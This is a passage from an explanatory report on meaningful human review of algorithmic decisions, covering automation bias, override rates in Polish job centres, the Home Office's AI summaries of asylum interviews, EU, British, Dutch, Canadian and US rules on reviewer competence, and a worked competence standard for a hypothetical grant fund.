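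The Dutch draft recommends quality checks on reviewers' work but warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. In one of its examples, an intermediary tells insurance claims assessors not to favour policyholders too often, so assessors who can override the tool also know which overrides their employer wants.

To support reviewers, the draft suggests access to a confidential adviser, help from colleagues, and teams that share responsibility for a decision. Sharing a task did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator study, so a team won't necessarily notice more mistakes than one person. But a team may still help a reviewer who has noticed a mistake and is nervous about acting on it alone.

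### Profiling in Polish job centres

Poland's job centres show that reviewers may make little use of a formal right to override. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) examines, from the counsellors' perspective, a profiling tool the centres used from 2014. The software scored the answers to 24 questions about each unemployed person. It took eight answers from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. It then assigned the person to one of three profiles, and the counsellor could change the assignment. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to most of the help on offer and could not appeal.

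Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. Although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and at that caseload 0.58% is between one and two changes per counsellor.

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to override the tool even though they were critical of it, which makes such a low rate more worrying. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

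AlgorithmWatch attributes the low rate mainly to a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. A counsellor who changed a profile also had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. The Dutch draft quotes a passage from the 2022 study in which one counsellor recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

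The override rate understates counsellors' influence, because they could affect the profile before the software calculated it. For example, the list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors chose the nearest option, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions", and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. This kind of discretion does not always help the applicant, and it leaves no override for anyone to check.

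Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data the tool used. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019. Its low override rate was not the reason it ended.

Having to justify an override does not always stop people from making one. Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated, and they still did so in about a third of flagged cases. The two systems differed in many ways, but a supervisor who hears the reasons straight away may deter staff less than a ministry that might ask for them months later.

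### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Even with enough time and authority, a reviewer who sees the score first may read the file with that score in mind. The Dutch draft suggests that numbers carry extra weight because they look precise. In its example, an interviewer doubts a job applicant's leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer finds an impression harder to defend than a number, and may start to doubt that impression.

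One remedy is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order on simulated judicial decisions. Participants judged defendants and saw a supposed AI system's support either before or after making their own judgement. Incorrect support made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it first.

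Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Perhaps people become attached to an answer once they have written it down. But recording provisional answers did not lengthen the task, so the method may take less time than managers expect.

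Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the override condition. Suppose Reviewer A, who overrides 50% of the fund's wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, starts judging applications before seeing the recommendations and now overrides 60% and 8%. The reviewer corrects 4 more of the 40 wrong recommendations but overturns about 5 more of the 160 right ones, so accuracy does not improve. If the override rate for right recommendations had risen only to 6%, the reviewer would have overturned fewer than 2 more of them, and accuracy would have improved.

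The Dutch draft also describes a process in which the algorithm and the reviewer assess different things, so the reviewer does not have to accept or reject a score. In its example, an algorithm uses a customer's rating to assess whether a complaint about a delivery driver needs investigation, while a person assesses whether the complaint is specific and serious. The company decides only when it has both assessments. A fund could similarly use software to check only the budget and eligibility, and have a reviewer assess only the research plan.

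### Prompts that force reflection

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants made decisions about healthier meals, some of them with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants had to decide before they saw the advice in one design, click to request it in another, and wait for it in the third. Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only a recommendation and an explanation.

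Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. An organisation that chooses its software by staff preference may therefore choose the design that protects applicants least. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the designs.

A prompt that works in a single session may stop working after a month, as anyone who has clicked through cookie notices will know. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how users change with repeated exposure. They separate two effects:

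overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect of advice is the change in results when someone first receives it. The habituation effect is the difference between having had advice all along and receiving it for the first time now. Adding the two gives the overall effect of having had advice all along, and the same calculation can be applied to a prompt. If a prompt raises accuracy by 6 percentage points at first and habituation lowers it by 5, the lasting gain is only 1 point, but a short experiment would show a gain close to 6.

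The Dutch draft suggests keeping reviewers alert by varying how the output appears, adding control questions, and regularly giving them cases without a recommendation. It also warns that changing the presentation can change the decision, which would be unfair if the output for two similar applicants were presented differently. Withholding the recommendation seems less likely to cause this unfairness, as long as the organisation chooses the cases at random.

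### Hidden advice, uncertainty and explanations

An organisation can also show recommendations only when they are likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2023), Noti and Chen tested an algorithm that advised people only when it predicted that they would benefit. In a judicial task about defendants awaiting trial, these people made better decisions than people who received advice in a fixed way.

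However, nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. A tool can hide its low-confidence recommendations, such as those near the cut-off between funding and refusal, but it would still show a high-confidence recommendation to refuse the applicant who typed £400,000 instead of £40,000. Hiding advice also helps only if the reviewer does better without it. Suppose the fund's tool makes low-confidence recommendations on 100 applications, and 32 of them are wrong. A reviewer who judges 75% of such applications correctly would make 25 errors without advice, but one who judges 60% correctly would make 40.

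A less drastic option is to show how uncertain a recommendation is, for example by giving it a confidence score of 60% or 95%. Such scores are calibrated if, for example, 60% of the recommendations marked 60% turn out to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people trust the AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but this alone did not improve their decisions. People who know that a recommendation is doubtful still need knowledge that lets them do better than the tool.

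Reviewers also need to understand what a confidence score means. According to the Dutch draft, a risk score of 0.5 is nearly useless if the reviewer doesn't know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. The draft also favours a neutral display over a red one, which may suggest fraud before anyone has checked. Another option is to show scores from two models. In the admissions experiment described earlier, the two models gave 73% of applicants different scores, so officers who saw both could tell how much a score depended on the choice of model.

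Telling a reviewer why the tool recommended a refusal does not necessarily help them find mistakes in its reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People and AI together did no better with explanations than without them. This fits the review by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations without feedback were associated with worse results.

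Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions, depending on how much effort the task and the explanation demanded. For the mistyped application, "the requested amount exceeds the limit" would be useful because the reviewer can compare the amount with the itemised costs in seconds. "The research plan lacks originality" would be much less useful because the reviewer would have to assess the whole plan to check it.

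For a fund with a moderately accurate tool, the research best supports having reviewers read the file without the score first, then showing them the recommendation, its confidence level and a pointer to the evidence behind it. The studies mostly tested these features one at a time, on tasks unlike assessing grant applications, so a fund would have to try the combination on its own staff.

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

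All these designs assume that the reviewer can see the evidence. When a language model summarises the file, it also selects the evidence the reviewer sees first. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses such a tool in asylum claims, where the transcript of a claimant's interview can exceed 50 pages. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. According to a legal opinion quoted by EIN, an immigration law website, the tool creates "new text" and does not merely index the source.

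Suppose a claimant says that the police released him after his cousin paid a bribe, and the summary says only that they released him. The decision-maker may conclude that the police had lost interest in him, and nothing in the summary would look wrong.

The Home Office tested the tool in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that staff with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups. In a survey with only 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

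The pilot does not show how decision-makers deal with a bad summary, because technical specialists checked every summary before use and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries. None of the 11 people interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence, since people in the automation bias experiments followed advice they considered unreliable.

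The Home Office put the tool into operation on 27 April 2026 without the same safeguard. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, reports that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. It also reports a higher error rate in these live checks than in the pilot. According to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), 45 of the 203 summaries checked failed, or 22%. If the Home Office drew the sample at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The tool has not necessarily become worse, because summaries may fail a live check for smaller faults than those that led to removal from the pilot. A newer model might also make fewer mistakes.

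The government responds that staff do not depend on the summary. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Alsherif and Deen object that staff do not have to verify the AI's output against the original. Both statements can be true, because someone can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary. But someone who has just read a clear one-page account may skim the transcript for confirmation.

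Staff saved 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that they spent about 72 minutes on the transcripts without a summary and 49 with one. Some of the saving may be harmless, since staff said that the summary refreshed their memory of a case. If the rest comes from reading less of the transcript, staff are skipping part of the check that the minister describes. The evaluation does not separate these two sources of saving.

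An easy improvement would be for the summary to state where in the transcript each fact appears. The pilot version left out these references to keep the tool simple, and some users said it saved them little time as a result. References would help a reader check what the summary includes, but not find what it leaves out. The claimant is best placed to notice an omission, but the Home Office neither tells claimants about the summary nor lets them correct it, though Illingworth notes that they can correct the record of the interview itself.

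### Where extra minutes help most

At the fund, slower review keeps most of the time saving that justified the tool. Reading only the top 200 applications for half an hour each saves 400 of the 500 hours needed to read them all. Cutting each review to 6 minutes saves only 80 more. Most of the saving therefore comes from leaving the other applications unread, which means missing the 20 deserving ones among them.

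The objection is stronger for an agency that has to decide every case, like the Home Office. Its tool can save staff time only by making each decision faster. If a proper check uses up all the time saved, the agency can justify the tool only by showing that it improves decisions, because any remaining saving would come from staff not checking properly.

Organisations can also make better use of the same review hours. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that an AI's prediction influenced people less when they had more time. They then gave people more time on cases where the AI had low confidence. Combined with an explanation, this improved results when the AI was both unsure and wrong.

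Suppose a reviewer for the fund corrects 30% of wrong recommendations with 3 minutes per file, 50% with 6 minutes and 60% with 9 minutes. Suppose also that the tool can identify its 100 least certain recommendations, and that these include four-fifths of its wrong refusals and wrong approvals. The table compares three ways to use the same 20 hours, leaving aside any correct recommendations the reviewer overturns.

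| How the fund spends 20 hours | Wrong refusals corrected, out of 10 | Wrong approvals corrected, out of 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes on every file | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 9 minutes on recommended refusals, 3 on approvals | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 9 minutes on uncertain recommendations, 3 on the rest | 5.4 | 16.2 | 21.6 |

Spending more review time on uncertain cases gives the best overall results, but only by a small margin, because the extra minutes on those files improve decisions less than the minutes taken from other files. Spending more time on refusals saves one more deserving applicant from refusal but also leads the fund to support six more undeserving projects. A benefits agency might accept that trade-off more readily than a fund with a fixed budget.

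On these figures, the first few minutes spent on each file are the most useful. Raising the time per file from 3 to 6 minutes takes 10 more hours and corrects 8 more errors, while going from 6 to 9 minutes takes another 10 hours and corrects only 4. Three of those 4 corrections would stop undeserving grants, and one would save a deserving applicant from rejection. If half of the 20 deserving applications below the cut-off are between ranks 201 and 300, as in the earlier example, the fund could instead spend the second 10 hours reading 20 applications from that band in full, and would find two deserving applicants on average.

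## What a reviewer must know, and who sets the standard

A reviewer who can't tell a workable research plan from an unworkable one will judge a plan no better in nine minutes than in three. Most rules on human review therefore require competent reviewers, but they rarely define competence or describe how an organisation could check that a reviewer has it.

### Three parts of competence

Competence in reviewing AI recommendations has three parts, and it is easiest to define each by what the reviewer can do:

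- Subject knowledge: the reviewer can decide the application correctly without the tool.
- Knowledge of the tool: the reviewer can say what the score means, which data the tool lacks, and how often and where it makes mistakes.
- Skill in using advice: the reviewer notices when to doubt a particular recommendation, and leaves sound ones alone.

Reviewers need to know about the tool only if they see its advice. Suppose a grants officer at the fund has 15 years' experience but has never learned to read the scores. The application at rank 150 has a score of 85, meaning it outscored 85% of the year's applicants. The officer mistakes this for a mark out of 100, thinks the application excellent, and overrides the recommendation to refuse it, for a reason unrelated to its merits. The same officer might have decided the case well without seeing the score, as DWP's staff do when they check requests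 for advances.

A data scientist who helped build the tool has the opposite problem. They know that it ignores attachments, so they open the one submitted with the application ranked 150 and find a letter in which a charity promises the applicant £5,000. They don't know whether the fund's rules count a promise as matching money, so they can tell that the recommendation is doubtful but not whether it is wrong. If the score were hidden, they would have no basis for judging the application.

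The officer could learn what the score means and what the tool leaves out in an afternoon, with a two-page fact sheet, whereas the data scientist might need years to learn to judge research plans. If an organisation can't find both kinds of knowledge in one person, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide cases work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. That seems sensible for the first two parts of competence, but the third is harder to share, because the person reading the file has to notice that something is wrong before they can ask a colleague about it.

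Nor does the third part follow automatically from subject knowledge, since wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

### What a reviewer can do with an error rate

The fund's tool is wrong 20% of the time overall, but it is wrong in 30 of its 100 recommendations to fund and in only 10 of its 100 recommendations to refuse. Suppose that a reviewer working alone would correctly judge 75% of the applications in each group, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's.

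| Recommendation | Tool's errors | Times the reviewer disagrees | Times the reviewer is right to disagree | Errors if the reviewer always overrides when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund (100) | 30 | 40 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Refuse (100) | 10 | 30 | 7.5 | 25 |

A reviewer who always followed their own judgement would make 50 errors, 10 more than the tool. If they knew how often the tool errs on each kind of recommendation, they could follow their own judgement on the recommendations to fund and accept the recommendations to refuse, which would leave 35 errors. Their subject knowledge is the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from knowing the two separate error rates instead of a single overall rate.

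This policy would still refuse all 10 deserving applicants in the second group. To help those applicants, the reviewer has to tell the 7 or 8 disagreements in which the reviewer is right from the 22 or 23 in which the reviewer is wrong. A specific fact that the tool missed, such as itemised costs that don't match the requested amount, might make this possible, but a general feeling that the application is better than its rank won't. Most of the skill in using advice is noticing such facts and not overriding the tool without them.

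### The EU's AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, divides responsibility for competent review between the company that supplies a tool and the organisation that uses it. The strictest duties apply to tools that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing these tools to understand the tools' capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

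Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It doesn't specify what the competence is necessary for. The Act's recital 73, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds "to carry out that role", so someone who oversees loan decisions presumably has to know about lending, which would rule out a data scientist who doesn't.

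For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even then, the Act provides no way to show that either person is competent.

Neither article yet applies to tools that rank applications. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, public benefits and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from August 2026 in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Annex III doesn't obviously cover a private fund that supports projects, so such a fund may never have to comply with Articles 14 and 26.

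Article 4, on "AI literacy", has applied since February 2025 to nearly every organisation that supplies or uses AI at work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the original wording with the weaker version introduced by the omnibus. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before enforcement of the literacy rule began, so authorities had no real chance to enforce the stricter wording.

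The EU's reasons, given in recital 8 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), are that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller businesses in particular. That is a fair point about a café that uses a chatbot to write its menus, but a poor reason to relax the standard for a bank. From December 2027, however, banks will also have to comply with Article 26(2), which requires the people who oversee a high-risk tool to be competent, not just to have been offered a course.

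The amended Article 4 also requires the Commission to publish practical examples and the European AI Board, a body of national representatives, to recommend common objectives. The examples and objectives could become the closest thing the EU has to a syllabus.

### British and Dutch guidance

One of the five criteria in the ICO's draft guidance is that a reviewer be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". Read literally, this requires knowledge of the system but not of the subject of the applications. A data scientist would therefore meet the criterion and a grants officer would not, even though most applicants would prefer to have the officer review their application.

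ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, is more balanced. It calls for reviewers with "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions". Under the toolkit, organisations should check reviewers' qualifications, train them, give them a manageable caseload, and log every override with its reasons. They should also have a way to reopen cases if there is "one rogue human reviewer".

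The toolkit recommends a written plan for testing the AI system, with a sampling method, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance. It recommends no equivalent plan for testing the reviewers. An organisation could therefore follow every recommendation and know its software's error rate precisely without knowing how often its reviewers are wrong.

The Dutch draft comes closest to covering all three parts. It says reviewers should have the knowledge and skills to make the decision, a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, and training on automation bias and algorithm aversion. The same authority's earlier advice on tax returns also expected officials to know how the selection worked. One of the draft's questions for organisations is whether reviewers could decide without the algorithm. The draft warns that a reviewer with no insight into the algorithm would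 in effect have to repeat the whole process to evaluate a result. That reviewer may still reach a good decision, but the organisation will save no time.

The draft also contains sample questions for testing what reviewers know. Adapted to the fund, they might include:

- How would this application's rank change if the applicant asked for £40,000 instead of £400,000?
- Which parts of the application affect the rank most?
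- Which groups does the tool rank low more often than others?
- How often is it wrong, and how would you recognise a likely mistake?

These are good questions because a reviewer can't answer them by repeating that AI has limitations. The authority also advises trainers not to present the algorithm as infallible, and not to encourage reviewers to adjust decisions to suit the organisation, for instance to keep customers. It doesn't say how many correct answers are enough.

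The law sometimes requires training. According to the Dutch draft, the court in the Austrian case about job seekers held that advisers must receive training and instructions so that they don't adopt the tool's results uncritically.

### Canada, the United States and the standards bodies

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that merely support an official's decision, including those with a human in the loop. A federal department therefore can't avoid its training duties by adding a reviewer. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation with meaningful human review falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

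The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the duties. The April 2024 version required departments to train employees well enough in the system's design and function to review, explain and oversee it. The amount of training depended on the system's impact, rated from 1 to 4. Employees had to complete courses at level 3, while level 4 required recurring courses and a way to verify that employees had completed them. Verifying completion helps, but it doesn't show that an employee can spot a wrong recommendation.

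Amendments on 24 June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also requires departments to have experts examine any system at level 2 or above. As in the British toolkit, the software is examined more closely than the caseworker.

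In the United States, the White House budget office, OMB, issued a memo in April 2025 that sets minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. Agencies that can't properly reduce the risks must stop using the system. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* lists seven practices, one of which is "sufficient training and assessment" of the people who operate the AI or use its output. The assessment requirement goes further than most of the other rules, since it implies that someone checks what staff have learned, but the summary gives no content or pass mark for it. According to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, agencies had a year to show they were following the practices.

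A later memo on buying AI may make it easier to teach reviewers about a tool. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that suppliers must provide user guides and scores on tests of accuracy and bias. An agency would still have to measure the error rate on its own applications, because a model that does well on a general benchmark may do badly on disability claims.

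Technical standards could fill in the details, but they haven't yet. A supplier that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, had missed two deadlines and were still developing the rest, including a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1). In the meantime, organisations can turn to advice from national authorities, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

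The international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to decide what competence its staff need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of this. ISO's separate work on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is guidance, and neither gives a pass mark for reviewers.

| Rule | Subject knowledge | Knowledge of the tool | Using advice | Test |
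|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Implied by "competence" | Yes | Awareness of automation bias | None |
| ICO draft guidance | Implied at most | Yes | Implied at most | None |
| ICO audit toolkit | In general terms | In general terms | Optional exercise with misleading information | No pass mark |
| Dutch draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sample questions, no pass mark |
| Canadian directive (2024) | Not in the training duty | Yes | Ability to review and oversee | Proof of completion at level 4 |
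| US memo | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | Assessment, with no stated pass mark |

None of these rules requires a minimum period of practice either. One reason is that they cover very different work, and no single pass mark could suit asylum claims, car loans and arts grants. Lawmakers can be more exact when the task is uniform. EU aviation rules require people who screen baggage by X-ray to requalify at least every three years, and those who train in a classroom or on a computer must do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. A screener's answer can be checked against what is in the bag, whereas experts may disagree about a grant application. A regulator could still require each organisation to set its own test and publish the pass mark.

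### Whether training works

Warning reviewers about the AI's faults is the cheapest training, but warnings alone did little in Skitka's flight simulator or in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination. So it is worrying that the AI Act deals with automation bias mainly by keeping overseers aware of it.

More specific teaching can reduce some errors. In Skitka's later experiment, which compared students flying alone with students in pairs, some participants were trained on automation bias and the errors it causes. They made fewer errors of commission than the others, but no fewer errors of omission. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives the person something to check, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid fails to announce. A similar course at the fund might make reviewers question a doubtful refusal without helping them notice what the tool had left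 out.

The EDPS recommends training radiologists in the strengths and limitations of AI tools. It cites the mammography study in support, but that study didn't test any training.

Practice with planted mistakes has better support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were told only that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant information afterwards. The training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it, and with 24 participants the size of the benefit is uncertain.

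Planted mistakes may be most useful when the AI is nearly always right. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images, like luggage X-rays, for tools such as hammers. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In a follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, brief practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert through long stretches with few targets.

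However, the practice worked largely by making people more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. Reviewers who practise on files full of planted mistakes may likewise override more recommendations, both wrong and right. If the tool is very accurate, even a slight rise in false alarms could cancel the benefit. Trainers should therefore include many correct recommendations and tell reviewers how the error rate in the exercise compares with the real one.

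Practice is probably useful only with feedback on each answer, though the review by Berger and colleagues supports this only indirectly. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that organisations need most, in which trained and untrained caseworkers review the same applications some months after the training.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who was competent on the first day may not stay so. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect" that captures this:

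skilling effect = result after losing the tool − result of never having had it

Suppose reviewers who have used the fund's tool for three years judge 68% of applications correctly when it is offline, while comparable colleagues who have never used it judge 75% correctly. The skilling effect is the difference, −7 percentage points. It could also be positive, since a good tool may teach people what to look for. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring it with a trial in which some staff always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. The staff who stop using it provide the evidence about skill, and most trials have no such group.

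The best-known evidence of lost skill is medical. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

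A fall that large in three months is alarming, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. A trial with a group that never used AI would have distinguished between these explanations.

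If the tool caused the decline, the study casts doubt on the popular remedy of having people handle some cases without AI. The doctors performed 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, far more than most employers would allow, and their results still fell. Unaided cases may preserve skill only if people learn whether they got them right.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who rarely practised could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks. Judging an application is almost entirely thinking,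 so reviewers' skills may be more like the ones the pilots had trouble with.

An office can lose a skill without noticing. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a 2023 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, describes an accounting firm whose software handled clients' fixed assets. Staff and managers had become complacent, and they did not realize how much expertise they had lost until the firm stopped using the software. The study covers only one firm, but the firm's work resembles case review more closely than flying or endoscopy does.

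New staff may never acquire the skill at all. A reviewer who joins the fund after it adopts the tool may never have ranked two applications without help. In ten years, an office like the Allegheny hotline may have few people left who learned the job before the tool existed.

### A competence standard for the fund

No rule provides a ready-made standard, but the fund could write its own. The version below assumes the fund is in the UK and wants its reviewers' involvement to count as meaningful.

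| What the reviewer must do | What the requirement rests on |
|---|---|
| Explain what a rank means, name the data that the tool ignores, and give its error rates for recommendations to fund and to refuse | Law, as the ICO's draft guidance interprets it |
| Decide 20 past applications without the tool, and agree with an expert panel on at least 14 | Judgement; the Dutch draft supports the aim but not the numbers |
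| Review 20 more with recommendations, 6 of them wrong, and receive feedback after each; correct at least 4 and overturn no more than 2 of the 14 sound ones | Evidence for practice and feedback; judgement for the numbers |
| Decide one live application in ten without a recommendation, then see a colleague's independent decision | Weak evidence that skills fade; judgement for the remedy and the share |
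| Repeat the tests every year, and whenever the tool changes | Judgement |

The pass mark of 14 is a compromise. A reviewer who judges 75% of applications correctly would pass about 79% of the time, and someone who tossed a coin would pass about 6% of the time. A second attempt on fresh files raises those figures to 95% and 11%. A higher mark would keep out more guessers but fail more good reviewers, and the fund has few to spare.

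The limits in the third row come from the override condition. A reviewer who barely passed, and then performed equally well on live cases, would correct about 27 of the tool's 40 wrong recommendations and overturn about 23 of its 160 right ones, for a net gain of only 4 correct decisions. If they overturned 3 of the 14 sound recommendations instead, they would introduce more errors than they corrected.

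The fund sets its own pass marks, so it may be tempted to lower them when a deadline is close and two reviewers have failed. It should set the marks before anyone takes the tests, and the panel should decide who passes, not the manager responsible for the deadline.

At half an hour per file, the two main tests would take each of the two reviewers about 20 hours, for a total of 40 of the 100 hours the fund has for reading that year. The fund could instead use that time to read 80 applications from ranks 201 to 300, and would find about 8 deserving ones. Training would need to prevent more than 8 errors a year to be the better use of the time. It would prevent 18 if it turned two people like Reviewer B into people like Reviewer A, but no experiment has yet shown that a short course can do that for people who review applications.

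## How to test whether a review process works

The fund can learn whether training prevents errors only by measuring its reviewers' decisions before and after the course. An auditor or a court likewise needs evidence of how reviewers make decisions when an organisation says that they assess every application. Most organisations already have some relevant figures, such as how often reviewers override the tool and how long they take. But nominal and substantive review can produce similar figures, so tests that control what reviewers see provide better evidence.

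### What an override rate can show

The override rate sets an upper limit on the share of a tool's mistakes that reviewers corrected. If reviewers override a share *r* of all recommendations and a share *e* is wrong, they corrected at most *r* / *e* of the wrong ones. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, so they overrode 5%. If the system was wrong 20% of the time, the officers corrected at most a quarter of its mistakes. If it was wrong 3% of the time, they could have corrected all of them. A low override rate is therefore evidence of poor review only when combined with an independent estimate of the tool's error rate.

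A high override rate is no more reassuring, because Reviewers A and B overrode the AI almost equally often but only one of them reduced errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

Comparing reviewers is more informative if the organisation assigns files at random. If most reviewers override 10% of recommendations, someone who works the same way has less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of overriding none in 100 files. A reviewer with that record may not be reading the files, or the others may be overriding too much, so an auditor still has to look at the cases.

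According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO sensibly says organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of genuine assessment, which the organisation has to supply.

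### Time, reasons and appeals

Review times are most useful as evidence when they are very short, as they were at Cigna. Longer times prove little by themselves, so an auditor should compare them with the length of the files. If reviewers spend four minutes on both a 1,000-word application and an 8,000-word one, they are probably skipping most of the longer one. The auditor also needs the timestamp of each decision, because a daily average can hide a batch of refusals signed all at once.

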